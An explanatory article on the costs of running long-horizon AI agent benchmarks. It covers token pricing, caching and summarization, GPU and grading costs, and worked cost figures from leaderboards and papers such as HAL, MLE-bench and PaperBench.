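# What it costs to run long-horizon agent benchmarks

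## What an agent benchmark run is and what has to be paid for

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing an AI agent. The agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding its next step. Long-horizon benchmarks use tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days. A typical task is to fix a bug in a large codebase. AI companies, academic groups and government institutes run these benchmarks to find out what new models can do, and the testing now needs its own budget. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000.

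### From the task prompt to the grade

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software faults reported on GitHub. To run one of its tasks, the evaluator's software first starts a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the code, where the agent can break things without harm. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs the loop. It sends the model a prompt with standing instructions, a description of each tool and the text of the bug report. The model replies with a request to open a file. The scaffold opens the file in the sandbox, adds its contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then replies with another request, such as a search, an edit or a test. Each such exchange is a turn.

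The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or uses up its token budget. Tokens are the units of text by which providers bill model use, each roughly four characters in English. The budget is the most tokens an agent may use on one attempt. A grader then runs the project's tests. The attempt passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no others have broken.

That whole sequence, one agent's single attempt at one task, is a rollout. A full run takes one agent through every task of the benchmark once. Since the same agent may pass a task today and fail it tomorrow, evaluators often repeat the rollout, and each repeat is a trial. (Usage varies. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* a trial is any attempt at a task, and plenty of people say "run" for a single rollout, so a published "cost per run" may refer to one task or to five hundred.)

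An agent benchmark always tests the model and the scaffold together, and the choice of scaffold affects the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' token spending, cites a comparison in which the same model, building the same software feature to the same standard of review, cost about 2.5 times as much in some scaffolds as in others.

A question-and-answer item needs almost none of this machinery. The evaluator sends one prompt, gets one answer and checks it. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a 500-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs less than three cents. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on SWE-bench Verified. An average task consumed about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-round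 chat about code.

Failures on long tasks also cost more, because an agent that is stuck usually keeps rereading files and trying again. The models that Bai and colleagues tested generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. This is why evaluators set a token budget. They often summarize the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which they expect an agent to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

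### The cost formula

The bill for testing one agent on one benchmark is:

> cost = tasks × trials × (model fees + machine time + grading) + fixed costs

The number of rollouts is the number of tasks times the number of trials per task. Five hundred tasks with four trials each make 2,000 rollouts, so every extra dollar per rollout adds $2,000 to the total. Model fees are what the provider charges for tokens. Machine time is the rent for the sandbox, including GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour) if the task needs them. Grading may mean running a test suite, which costs almost nothing, or paying a second model or an expert to read the work.

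The fixed costs are the same for ten rollouts or ten thousand. They include setup, which could take a person-week for a single benchmark before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for it. They also include human baselines, which means paying people to attempt the same tasks so that the agent's score can be compared with theirs. Someone also has to watch the runs, restart the ones that crash and read the transcripts.

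The cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. An agent that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $16 per success.

### Why input tokens dominate

Model fees are the least intuitive term in the formula because the model keeps no memory from one call to the next. The scaffold must resend any information about earlier work that the model needs. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* states that, for live voice models, the customer pays on every turn for that turn's new tokens plus all the tokens accumulated from previous turns.

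Suppose an agent adds *a* tokens to the conversation on each turn, counting both what the model writes and what the tools return. On turn 1 it reads *a* tokens, on turn 2 it reads 2*a*, and on turn *T* it reads *Ta*. The total over *T* turns is

> a × (1 + 2 + … + T) = a·T(T+1)/2

With 2,000 tokens per turn and 100 turns, the agent reads about 10.1 million tokens, although the conversation at the end is only 200,000 tokens long. At an illustrative $5 per million input tokens that is about $50. With 200 turns it reads about 40.2 million, for about $201. Twice the turns, four times the bill. (Bai and colleagues call the growth of input tokens exponential. For an agent that adds about the same amount each turn it is quadratic, which is bad enough.)

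Output tokens typically cost five times as much as input tokens, but the model writes each one only once. If the model wrote a quarter of those 2,000 tokens per turn, its output over 100 turns would be 50,000 tokens, or $1.25 at $25 per million.

Anyone setting or reading a token budget can be off by a factor of 50, because there are two valid ways to count tokens. The agent in the 100-turn example used 200,000 tokens if you count each piece of text once, and 10.1 million if you count it every time the model reads it.

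### Caching

Hardly anyone pays the $50, because providers discount repeated input. While a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token that depend only on the text up to that point. The provider can store these results and reuse them when the next prompt begins with the same text. This is called prompt caching, and the discounted tokens are called cached tokens. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of how developers get caching wrong, explains that the match has to be exact from the first token onward. Caching suits an agent's conversation well because each prompt is the previous one with something added at the end.

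In the 100-turn example, 200,000 of the 10.1 million input tokens are new, and the other 9.9 million are rereads. The new tokens cost $1.00 at full price, and the rereads cost $4.95 at the cached price, which is a tenth of that. Caching therefore cuts the input bill from about $50 to about $6, before output tokens and any surcharge for writing to the cache. For 200 turns, the bill falls from $201 to about $22. Doubling the turns still multiplies the cached bill by 3.7, because caching lowers the price of each reread but doesn't reduce the number of rereads.

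Rereads make up 98% of input in the example, and measured figures are similar. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), cached tokens were 96% of input volume for the four coding agents. Bai and colleagues found that cached tokens were Claude Sonnet 4.5's largest item in both volume and dollars in every phase of the work. (They put the price of an output token at roughly 80 times that of a cached one, but Anthropic's list prices for that model, $15 and $0.30 per million, give a ratio of 50.) exe.dev's *expensively quadratic* estimates that cached reads probably dominate a coding agent's costs once the conversation reaches 50,000 tokens, which the example agent does on turn 25. Real agents can add much more than 2,000 tokens a turn. *Watch out for cache read costs* describes a 100-turn session on Claude Opus 5 with an average context of about 330,000 tokens, in which cached reads cost $16.31.

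The discount has recently grown. The table applies list prices per million tokens to the 100-turn example, leaving out output tokens and cache-writing surcharges. The prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) for Opus 5, its *Pricing* for Opus 5.5, and its *Claude Fable 5.2*; OpenAI's *Flagship models*; and Google Cloud for the Gemini models.

| Model | New input | Output | Cached input | Example without caching | Example with caching |
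|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 (10%) | $50.50 | $5.95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 (5%) | $40.40 | $2.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 (2.5%) | $80.80 | $3.58 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.40 (5%) | $80.80 | $5.56 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | $0.20 (5%) | $40.40 | $2.78 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | $0.15 (5%) | $30.30 | $2.09 |

At these rates, whether input dominates the cost depends on the price of rereads and the number of turns. Rereads overtake new input after 21 turns if they cost 10% of the input price, after 41 turns at 5%, and after 81 turns at 2.5%. On Claude Fable 5.2, the 100-turn agent's rereads would cost $1.98 and its output about $2.00. By 200 turns, the rereads would cost about twice as much as the output.

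Several smaller charges apply alongside the discount. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to write text to a cache that lasts five minutes, and twice the input price for one that lasts an hour. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. Google Cloud will start charging 1.25 times the input price for cache writes on Gemini 4 Neon on January 12, 2027. For some other Gemini models, Google lists an hourly fee for storing cached tokens. On Google's third-generation Pro model, the input price doubles once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens.

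In the example, the 1.25 multiplier adds only 25 cents. Cache expiry can add more. Agents on long tasks often run slow commands, and if the agent starts a ten-minute build on turn 50 with a cache that lasts five minutes, the scaffold has to write about 100,000 tokens to the cache again. At $6.25 per million tokens, that costs 62 cents, compared with 5 cents for a cached read.

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured what caching saves in practice. They ran research agents on four models, with 40 sessions per condition, against a baseline in which a random string at the front of every prompt defeated the cache. The best caching strategy for each model cut the bill by 41% to 80%. This is less than the 88% saving on input calculated above, because output gets no discount and some rereads miss the cache. Most of the saving came from a fixed 10,000-token block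 of instructions, so the result is weak evidence of what caching saves on long histories. It is good evidence of what people lose by the common mistake of putting a timestamp near the top of the instructions or changing the list of tools between calls, since either defeats the cache as the random string did.

### Summarizing old history

To stop the quadratic growth, the scaffold has to send fewer tokens. *The Quadratic Cost of a Conversation* (2026) describes the crudest way, which is to keep only the most recent turns. This caps the cost of each turn, so the total bill grows linearly with the number of turns, but the model no longer sees earlier turns.

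Dropping the oldest turn works badly with caching because it changes the text near the start of the prompt, so nearly everything after it loses the discount. Reading a 50,000-token window at full price costs as much as reading 500,000 cached tokens at a tenth of the price, so keeping the whole history is cheaper if it is shorter than 500,000 tokens.

A scaffold can instead let the history grow to some limit, have the model write a summary, and continue from the summary alone. The cache then breaks once per summary instead of once per turn. Suppose the 200-turn agent does this every 50 turns, with summaries of 5,000 tokens. It reads about 11.3 million tokens instead of 40.2 million, including the reading needed to write the summaries. With caching at a tenth of the price, its input costs about $7.50 instead of $22. Another 200 turns would only roughly double that. A long enough run eventually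 needs some such step, because current Claude models can read at most a million tokens at once, and without summaries this agent would reach that limit on turn 500.

Summaries lose information, and recovering it can add to the cost of a run. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports a case in which removing 38.4% of the tokens returned by tools raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again. Changing how a scaffold summarizes also changes the agent being tested, and possibly its score.

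### List price, price after caching and amount paid

The list price is the provider's public price per token. A rollout's calculated cost is much lower with the cache discount than with every token charged at the full input or output price. The evaluator may have paid even less, and published figures mix all three amounts.

With Gemini 4 Carbon, input for the 100-turn rollout costs $40.40 at list price without caching, and $2.78 if every reread gets the cache discount. Until November 30, 2026, Google Cloud also returned half of customers' net spending on the model as credits, which lowers the cost to $1.39. The highest of these figures is 29 times the lowest for the same work. Anthropic's rate card excludes promotional prices from its list prices, so a cost reported "at list price" may not match what any customer paid that month.

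Anthropic adds 10% for processing confined to the United States, negotiates volume discounts case by case, and says that academic and research discounts may be available. It also takes 50% off requests that it can process in batches at its own pace. OpenAI takes 30% off some background requests if the customer will wait up to two hours, or 40% for up to eight hours. These discounts for delayed processing suit grading better than rollouts, because an agent can't send turn 51 until it has the answer to turn 50. With a two-hour window for each, 100 consecutive requests could take more than eight days.

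Companies that sell models sometimes grant credits for free or discounted use. Kapoor and colleagues priced their rollouts at the per-token rates of September 24, 2025, but they also thank OpenAI for API credits, so their $40,000 is the price of the model use at those rates and is more than the team spent on it.

Token counts are more useful than the dollar total for repricing someone else's run. OpenAI calculates its token charge by multiplying the counts of new input, cached input and output tokens by their respective rates. Anyone can use these three counts, plus the count of tokens written to the cache if the provider charges for those, to calculate what the same run would cost at another date's prices.

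## What full runs have cost in model fees

Kapoor and colleagues reported a $40,000 bill for 21,730 rollouts on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking that a team at Princeton University maintains. This is the best-documented bill for testing agents. HAL's dollar figures can't be used to estimate today's prices, because the models date from 2025 and few people would choose them now. They are still the best evidence of how much the cost of a full run varies and why, because the team publishes the cost, score, model and scaffold of each full run.

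HAL's software logs every model call, counts the tokens and applies September 2025 prices. The total covers only model fees, not the cost of the hundreds of virtual machines the team rents on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

### Why the average rollout is a poor guide

Dividing $40,000 by 21,730 rollouts gives an average of $1.84 per rollout. This average is a poor basis for a budget because it depends on the mix of models and benchmarks that one team chose.

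The paper's leaderboards list 184 full runs, which come to about 21,600 rollouts and $36,700. The team reported a higher figure, either because it rounded up or because it counted runs that aren't in the tables. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most expensive models, account for 28 of the runs and 46% of the money. Their rollouts cost $6.62 on average, compared with $1.03 across all other models.

Costs are just as uneven across benchmarks. SWE-bench accounted for 6% of the rollouts and 27% of the cost, while USACO, a set of programming olympiad problems, accounted for 18% of the rollouts and 3% of the cost. The average cost per rollout in a full run ranges from about $0.002 to $36.

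The token total is no better for budgeting. Kapoor and colleagues put it at 2.5 billion, which would make the average price $16 per million tokens. Input makes up most of an agent's tokens, yet that average is higher than the input price of any model they tested ($15 for Opus 4.1, and $3 or less for most of the others). The total therefore probably doesn't count every token each time a model read it, and multiplying it by current prices will give too low an estimate.

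### The range on each benchmark

The table gives the cost of running one agent on every task once. The medians, and all but two of the lowest and highest costs, come from the runs in the paper. The highest GAIA cost, for *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, and the lowest TAU-bench cost, for *Gemini 2.0 Flash High (February 2025)*, come from HAL's website.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Lowest | Median | Highest | Highest, per task |
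|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Looks up answers on the web | 33 | $2.18 | $16 | $780 | $23.63 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published results from a paper's code | 45 | $2.05 | $50 | $510 | $11.33 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need search and reasoning | 165 | $7.80 | $122 | $2,829 | $17.14 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on live websites | 300 | $5.03 | $276 | $1,610 | $5.37 |
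| SciCode | Writes code for scientific problems | 65 | $0.12 | $46 | $625 | $9.62 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyzes and plots data | 102 | $0.19 | $18 | $77 | $0.76 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes software faults | 50 | $4.16 | $248 | $1,790 | $35.79 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles an airline's customer requests | 50 | $0.31 | $38 | $180 | $3.61 |
| USACO | Solves olympiad programming problems | 307 | $1.46 | $56 | $276 | $0.90 |

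A benchmark with more tasks doesn't necessarily cost more to run. USACO has six times as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified Mini, but its median run cost less than a quarter as much. The median run cost about $5 per task on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 18 cents per task on USACO.

Two of the lowest figures are not much use. The $0.12 SciCode run prompted the model for an answer without tools, so it hardly counts as an agent run. The $4.16 SWE-bench run, with DeepSeek R1, solved none of the 50 tasks. The next cheapest SWE-bench run cost $4.72 and solved 12.

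On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper run scored higher than the most expensive one. On the ninth, SWE-bench, the most expensive run cost $1,790 and tied for first place at 54% with a run that cost $259.

### Model price

The cleanest comparison of two models is on USACO, where a full run with the same scaffold cost $276.19 on Claude Opus 4.1 and $1.46 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 189-fold difference. Opus 4.1's list price was 150 times Flash's for input and about 188 times for output. At Flash's prices, the tokens Opus used would have cost between $1.47 and $1.84, so the difference in list prices accounts for nearly the whole gap.

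On longer tasks, fees depend on how much text a model uses as well as on its prices. With SWE-Agent, a scaffold for fixing code, Opus 4.1 cost $1,789.67 and Flash cost $4.72, a factor of 379. Opus used a good deal more text, so even at Flash's prices its run would have cost $9.54 to $11.93, at least twice as much as Flash's.

A model with a lower price per token can even produce a higher bill. OpenAI's o4-mini was cheaper than GPT-5 for both input and output, but on SWE-bench with SWE-Agent it cost $259 at its low effort setting, against $163 for GPT-5. HAL priced both runs without any cache discount, so it's possible to work back from the bill to the input. In the conference version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues give the output as 7.27 million tokens for o4-mini and 2.32 million for GPT-5. What remains of each bill, divided by the input price, gives about 207 million input tokens for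 o4-mini and 112 million for GPT-5. (The extra reading may have been worth it, since o4-mini solved 27 tasks and GPT-5 solved 23.)

### Scaffold

HAL's best-known comparison uses the Online Mind2Web benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, a scaffold that controls a web browser through code, cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks. GPT-5 with SeeAct, which works from screenshots, cost $171 and completed 42%.

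This ninefold gap reflects a change of model as well as scaffold, though people often attribute it to the scaffold alone. HAL also ran Sonnet 4 with SeeAct, which cost $246 and completed 37% of tasks, so the two effects can be separated. Changing the scaffold divided the bill by 6.4, and changing the model divided it by another 1.4. The original two runs scored 42% and 40%, a difference of seven tasks out of 300, which is too small to show that either did better with one trial each.

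SeeAct was the cheaper of the two scaffolds in nine of the ten cases where HAL ran both with the same model and effort setting. Relative costs vary by benchmark, though. HAL's general-purpose scaffold, which allows up to 200 steps per task, cost less than the specialized one in 20 of 24 comparisons on three benchmarks, but usually scored lower. On ScienceAgentBench, it cost 2.7 to 27 times as much as the specialized scaffold and scored lower with all seven model settings that HAL tried with both.

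The $2,829 cost of one GAIA run is another scaffold effect. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, uses the run as an example of what GAIA can cost on a frontier model. The model was o3, which cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, well below the highest prices on HAL's list. The run used the general-purpose scaffold and scored 28.5%, while a run of o3 with a scaffold built for research questions cost $136 and scored 32.7%. The larger bill would cover 2.1 million tokens per question if they were all output, and several times as many if most were input. That run is an outlier, and a good reason to have a spending limit on each task.

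A limit on the number of steps doesn't keep fees low on its own. The browser agent on AssistantBench was limited to 20 steps, but Opus 4.1 at high effort still cost $23.63 per task, or at least $1.18 per step.

### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they reply, and a run at a higher setting often costs less than one at a lower setting. HAL's tables contain 43 pairs of runs in which one of four models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini) ran the same benchmark with the same scaffold at a lower and a higher setting. The higher setting was cheaper in 18 of those pairs.

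On USACO, high effort doubled o4-mini's bill from $21 to $44 and raised its score from 31% to 58%. But on SWE-bench, the higher setting cost less in all six pairs. One likely reason is that an agent that does more reasoning on each turn sometimes needs fewer turns, so it processes its history fewer times. Chance must also play a part, since HAL usually ran each setting only once.

Across all 43 pairs, a run at the higher setting cost between 0.27 and 3.1 times as much as one at the lower setting. Reasoning effort therefore had the smallest effect on cost of the three causes in HAL's data. Model price could change the cost by a factor of more than 100, and scaffold by a factor of more than 20. Kapoor and colleagues found that the extra reasoning left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of the 36 pairs they analyzed.

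### The $46,000 "reproduction"

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) adds up the costs on HAL's leaderboard and gets $46,000 for 242 full runs. The total is higher than $40,000 because the HAL team had added runs in the meantime. The Hugging Face article also cites this figure, calling it an independent reproduction of HAL, but Ndzomga is one of HAL's authors and did not repeat the runs. Both figures are totals of HAL's own costs at different dates, so the second can't confirm the first.

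Ndzomga's median costs for running one agent on each of seven HAL benchmarks (all but AssistantBench and ScienceAgentBench) add up to $790, and the highest costs add up to about $7,600.

The most expensive evaluation that HAL considered was Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, which Kapoor and colleagues skipped because they estimated it would cost about $20,000. That estimate probably covered more than one run. Sonnet 4's four runs on the benchmark (two scaffolds, two effort settings) cost $3,760 in total. Opus 4.1 cost five times as much per token, so the same token usage would have cost $18,800.

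### Exgentic and CLEAR

The Exgentic team spent $22,000 on its sweep and found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Exgentic is an open-source framework for testing general-purpose agents on many benchmarks without tuning them for any one. *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, the post that introduced its results, covers six benchmarks in coding, customer service, technical support, personal assistance and research. The leaderboard began with three models, and later additions brought it to five models and five scaffolds.

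These were the five highest-scoring combinations at launch, with the cost per success added.

| Scaffold | Model | Success | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | $11.70 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | $11.99 |
| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | $6.65 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | $1.06 |
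| ReAct + Shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | $6.10 |

The 33-fold spread reflects differences in both model and scaffold, though the Hugging Face article treats it as a measure of how much the scaffold matters. In this table, the model matters more. With Opus 4.5, the most expensive scaffold costs 2.3 times as much as the cheapest. With the ReAct scaffold, Opus 4.5 costs 5.7 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro, and both score 62%.

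CLEAR is a scheme for judging business agents on cost and reliability as well as accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* tested it by comparing six agents on 300 office tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, and found that agents tuned for accuracy alone cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as cheaper ones with comparable performance.

The range of 4.4 to 10.8 doesn't follow from the paper's data. The most accurate agent, Reflexion, scored 74.1% at $5.12 per task. The three agents the paper names as the best trade-offs scored 68.7% to 71.9% and cost $1.24, $0.31 and $0.27 per task, so Reflexion cost 4.1, 16.5 and 19 times as much. The same range appears in the paper's review of earlier work, where it is a result from the software company Aisera about single-domain agents, and it may have ended up in the headline by mistake. The per-task costs are better figures to cite, and they support the point more strongly. A full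 run cost $1,536 with Reflexion and $81 with the cheapest agent, and Reflexion scored about four percentage points higher.

### Bills for newer models

HAL's website now lists 26,597 rollouts, but the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. The last models added, from late 2025, were cheaper for the scores they achieved than earlier ones. On CORE-Bench Hard, Kapoor and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold as scoring 77.8% for $87.16, while Opus 4.1 in the older scaffold scored 51.1% for $412.42. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the top score on GAIA, at a cost of $178, and on SWE-bench Verified Mini, at $464.

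Token prices have fallen further since then. The tokens in HAL's $1,790 SWE-bench run would cost $477 at the current list price of Claude Opus 5.5, even without caching. This figure adjusts only for price and does not predict the cost of a new run, because a newer model would not use the same tokens.

Long tasks can still be expensive. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) describes a test of an Amazon agent that uses a Claude model to write computer-checkable mathematical proofs. The researchers stopped after 31 problems because the cost had passed $1,500, or more than $48 per problem, even though they had changed the agent's code to turn on caching.

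Some popular benchmarks have public scores but no detailed public cost data. When Ndzomga collected the data, the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, listed 101 agents but didn't track the cost of each run in as much detail as HAL does.

### How to read a cost figure

Two honest reports of the same evaluation can differ by a factor of ten or more. These questions catch most of the reasons.

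- Does the figure cover one task or all of them? Exgentic's $8.54 is for one task. HAL's $87.16 for CORE-Bench is for 45, or $1.94 each, so the bill that looks ten times larger is less than a quarter as much per task.

- Is it the whole benchmark? HAL used a random 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so its $163 run with GPT-5 implies about $1,630 for the full set. It also used 33 of AssistantBench's 214 tasks and 165 of GAIA's 450.

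- How many trials? HAL mostly ran each agent once. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks and five trials of each, so a full set of trials takes 445 rollouts. One trial is also a shaky basis for a cost estimate. GPT-5 on USACO costs $64 in HAL's paper and $117 on its website, apparently for two different runs, with scores within a point of each other.

- Which day's prices? An older copy of HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists a DeepSeek R1 run at $5.47. The paper has a run with the same model, scaffold and score at $73.19. Almost all the other costs on the page match the paper to the cent, so the likeliest explanation is that the team repriced the same tokens at a different provider's rates. Prices also move quickly on their own. OpenAI cut o3's by 80% within months of its release.

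- Does it include the cache discount? HAL's SWE-Agent costs don't. They charge every token at full price, even though the scaffold used caching, so the real bills were lower, perhaps by a lot. This also exaggerates the gap between SWE-Agent and HAL's general-purpose scaffold.

- Are the failures in it? *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* compares token use only on problems that both agents solved, where Amazon's agent used 6.9 times as many. That is a fair way to compare efficiency, but it leaves out part of what an evaluator pays for. In Exgentic's data, failed attempts cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones, so an agent that succeeds half the time spends 55% to 61% of its budget on failures.

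- What about runs that the team threw away? Kapoor and colleagues spent $1,000 testing a TAU-bench scaffold before they noticed that its built-in examples included questions from the test itself. They discarded every result. A budget with no room for this sort of thing is too small.

- Does it include grading and machines? HAL's per-run costs are model fees alone. The team also paid for virtual machines, used GPT-5 to look for problems in more than 2,000 transcripts, and corrected some CORE-Bench grades by hand, which raised Opus 4.5's score from 77.8% to 95.5%. On benchmarks where agents train models of their own, such as MLE-bench and PaperBench, the figure should also include GPU time.

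## GPU time, sandboxes, grading and staff

Some benchmarks test whether an agent can do machine-learning research, which requires it to train models. The agent writes a training script, runs it on a GPU, waits for the result and then tries something else. Renting the GPU costs the same whether the agent runs on a cheap language model or an expensive one, so these benchmarks have a minimum cost that falling token prices don't lower.

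### MLE-bench

MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) gave each agent up to 24 hours per competition on a machine with one Nvidia A10, a mid-range data-center GPU. A full run therefore takes up to 75 × 24 = 1,800 GPU-hours. OpenAI's o1-preview, in a scaffold built for Kaggle problems, used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens per full run.

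Chan and colleagues give no dollar total. The usual figure of about $5,500 comes from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an article by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers. The coalition prices an A10 at $1.50 an hour and an H100, a much faster chip, at $2.50, and puts the GPU time at $2,700. The model fees are $2,813 at o1-preview's list prices of $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens.

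At the list price of Claude Opus 5.5, the same tokens would cost $810, which is 71% less, but the total would fall by only 36%, to $3,510. Even if the tokens were free, the total would be $2,700.

The cost can be lower than this minimum. The 24 hours are a limit, and two of the three scaffolds that Chan and colleagues tried tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with one GPU, 9.1% with none and 10.2% with two. These differences are within the margin of error, so an agent that weak doesn't need a GPU. For evaluators who can't afford the whole benchmark, Chan and colleagues recommend the 22 easiest competitions, which take at most 528 GPU-hours, or $792.

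### Newer bills for MLE-bench

Those are 2024 figures, and a current agent can spend far more on tokens in 24 hours. *Praxist* (2026), which introduces a research agent of the same name, gives the model fees for two full runs. Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at its maximum thinking budget, cost $38,370, or $512 per competition. The Praxist agent, running on DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-pro, cost $3,054, or $41 per competition. The two did about equally well. Praxist won medals in 80% of competitions and Claude Code in 73%, but five of Claude Code's results went unscored. On the other 70, Claude Code had the better raw score 36 times and Praxist 33 times.

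Neither bill includes the H100 GPUs. Each agent could run up to eight experiments at once, each on its own GPU, for 24 hours per task (36 hours for five tasks). At EvalEval's rate, using one H100 constantly for each task would add $4,650 to a full run, and using eight would add $37,200. Praxist therefore probably cost more in GPU time than in tokens, and GPU time could have nearly doubled Claude Code's bill.

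GPU rental sets a minimum cost for a run, which is easiest to see when the model is very cheap. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes an agent that runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview and wins medals in 70% of the competitions. The paper mostly reports model fees only up to the first medal, but where the agent never won one, the fees cover the whole run. In one such competition, which involved identifying dog breeds, the agent used $0.53 worth of tokens in 24 hours, while renting even an A10 for that long costs $36.

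Evaluators have found a few ways to spend less on GPUs:

- **Sharing.** The experiments in *DataMaster* (2026) put four tasks on each GPU, which cuts GPU-hours by up to three quarters if the jobs don't slow each other down.
- **Doing without.** *Diversity over Scale* (2026) reports runs of the 22 easiest competitions on ordinary processors. Five small open-weight models working together cost $1.42 per competition in model fees, or $31 for the set, and won medals in 18% of them. ScienceFlow's agent won medals in 80%, though its stronger model must account for part of that gap.
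- **Reusing old results.** The team behind *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) ran its own agent on two consumer GPUs per task, which is up to 3,600 GPU-hours for a full run. It took its rivals' scores from the published results because running the complete benchmark was too expensive.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* asks an agent to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) estimate that a 12-hour rollout with o1 costs $400 in model fees, so a full run of 20 papers costs $8,000. Using a language model to grade the work adds $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total.

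The paper doesn't give a price for the GPUs. Each rollout uses one A10, so 20 rollouts take 240 GPU-hours, or $360 at EvalEval's rate. This brings the total cost to $9,680, close to EvalEval's figure of $9,500.

GPUs account for about half of the 2024 MLE-bench bill but only 4% of the PaperBench bill. The hourly GPU rent is the same, but o1's tokens cost about $33 an hour in PaperBench, while o1-preview's cost about $1.56 an hour in MLE-bench. Lower token prices would therefore greatly reduce a PaperBench bill.

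Some of the papers involve experiments on commercial models, so Starace and colleagues gave each agent an OpenAI account loaded with $1,000. If every agent spent all of it, a full run would cost another $20,000. The last step, rerunning the agents' code on a fresh machine to confirm the results, costs almost nothing because the scripts took 5.5 minutes on average.

PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper version in which the agent writes the code but doesn't have to show that it produces the results. It needs no GPU, and grading costs $10 per paper. Starace and colleagues expect its rollouts to take half as long, which would bring model fees down to $4,000. It is a weak substitute for the full benchmark, because o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

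### RE-Bench and ResearchGym

RE-Bench comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It has seven research-engineering tasks, each with a limit of eight hours on one to six H100s. EvalEval calculates a total of 56 to 336 H100-hours for all seven, or $140 to $840. The true figure is between those extremes because some tasks use more GPUs than others.

The $140 to $840 excludes model fees. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists a cost of about $123 for RE-Bench. Its $466 figure for PaperBench covers one rollout and its grading, so the $123 is probably for one task as well. Seven tasks would then cost $861 in model fees, bringing the total for a full run to about $1,000 to $1,700.

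ResearchGym takes five recent conference papers, removes the method each paper proposed, and asks the agent to invent one that beats the older methods. GPT-5 ran three times on each task, with limits per run of 12 hours on one A100 (the generation before the H100) and $10 in model fees. The 15 runs could use at most 180 GPU-hours and $150 in model fees. On the main part of each task, the agent spent $4.31 on average.

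EvalEval's figure of $540 to $1,260 for ResearchGym is based on 24-hour rollouts, but the main experiment used 12-hour rollouts. At that length, GPU time would cost $270 at the A10 rate or $450 at the H100 rate, so the whole experiment cost at most about $600. The agent may not have benefited from all 12 hours, since its scores leveled off after about nine. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best rollout on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results didn't improve.

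The table shows where each figure comes from. An asterisk marks GPU time priced at EvalEval's rates.

| Benchmark | GPU time for a full run | Model fees | Judge model | EvalEval's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, o1-preview (2024) | 1,800 A10-hours, $2,700* | $2,813, from the paper's token counts | None | $5,500 |
| PaperBench, o1 (2025) | 240 A10-hours, $360* | $8,000, paper's estimate | $1,320, paper's estimate | $9,500 |
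| PaperBench Code-Dev, o1 (2025) | None | $4,000, paper's estimate | $200, paper's estimate | $4,200 |
| RE-Bench | 56–336 H100-hours, $140–840* | About $861, from the ResearchGym paper | None | $140–840 |
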